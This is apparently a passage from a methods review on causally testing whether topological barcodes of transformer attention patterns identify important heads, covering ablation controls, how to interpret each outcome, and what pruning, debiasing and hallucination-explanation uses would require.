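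Comparing two equally large changes to the attention patterns comes closer to testing whether the barcode captures something the model uses than either intervention does alone. In one condition, researchers would move the patterns of acceptable sentences towards the barcodes of unacceptable ones. In the other, they would change the patterns by the same amount but hold the barcode fixed. If the first change lowers BERT's acceptability logit more, the barcode is tracking a relevant aspect of the attention. The search for new patterns should leave out the penalty on output changes, since any effect on the logit has to pass through the output. Because many patterns share a barcode, each condition needs several patterns per sentence.

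### What each result would permit

A null result is informative only if researchers decide beforehand which effects count as negligible, say those smaller than 5% of D, and the confidence interval then lies entirely within that range.

| Result | Permitted conclusion |
|---|---|
| The flagged heads do more damage than all the comparison sets, in several models. | Barcodes help to find heads that matter for this behaviour. The barcode need not describe the reason. |
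| They do more damage than random heads, but not more than heads matched on layer and output norm. | The ranking finds influential layers or heads with large outputs. |
| They do more damage than matched heads, but no more than heads chosen by entropy or sink attention. | Attention patterns help to find important heads, and topology is unnecessary for it. |
| The bottom k heads do as much damage as the top k. | The ranking does not order heads by causal importance. |
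| Single ablations have little effect, but ablating the group has a large one. | The model needs the group, and its members can partly replace one another. |
| Ablation has little effect, and later components make up the loss. | The model can do without the heads. It may still use them normally, so their direct effects need measuring. |
| Ablation has a negligible effect, no compensation appears, and the positive control works. | The behaviour depends little on these heads in this model and on these inputs. |
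| Ablation has little effect, and the positive control fails too. | None. |
| Ablating the output matters, but replacing the pattern does not. | The head matters, but not because of where it attends. |
| Relabelling the targets does as much damage as ablation. | Which tokens the head attends to matters, and the barcode does not record it. |

The row on compensation is the most likely to be misunderstood. A null result from ablation is not evidence that a flagged head does nothing, because other components can compensate for its removal (self-repair).

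### Which uses need a causal test?

A detector like TOHA does not need such an experiment, but its users need to recheck it after any change to the model, because fine-tuning could break the association it relies on.

The test needed to justify pruning depends on what is being removed. Leaving out barcodes to save computing time requires only testing the classifier without them. Removing heads from the model requires ablating all the low-ranked heads that would be removed, together, because a ranking could be right about its top ten heads and still place an indispensable previous-token head at the bottom.

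Debiasing needs a causal test because its purpose is to change what the model does. Varadarajan and Songdechakraiwut propose hot spots as targets, but these may combine opposite tendencies. For the examples about Norway, the researchers' metric ranged from −19.8 to 6.1 across heads. A causal test would have to choose heads using part of StereoSet, ablate them and measure the model's preferences on other examples, separately for each group.

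Random heads are an essential comparison here too. *Bias A-head?* found that masking random heads made measured bias worse, so masking can do harm even when the heads are chosen at random. A head can also affect several kinds of bias. *Fairness-Aware Structured Pruning in Transformers* (2023) found that the effects of GPT-2's heads on different social biases were positively correlated, except for religious bias, and that one head made all five of the biases examined worse. A debiasing study that measured only gender bias could therefore miss a benefit or harm in other biases.

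Explanation requires the strongest evidence. Ablation over many prompts can support the claim that a head contributes to hallucination on average. The claim that a head caused the model to give a particular wrong date is what Joshi and colleagues call counterfactual, meaning that it concerns how a single outcome would have differed. Rerunning the same prompt with the head altered can show that this intervention would have changed the answer, but not that the same head is responsible for the next wrong date.
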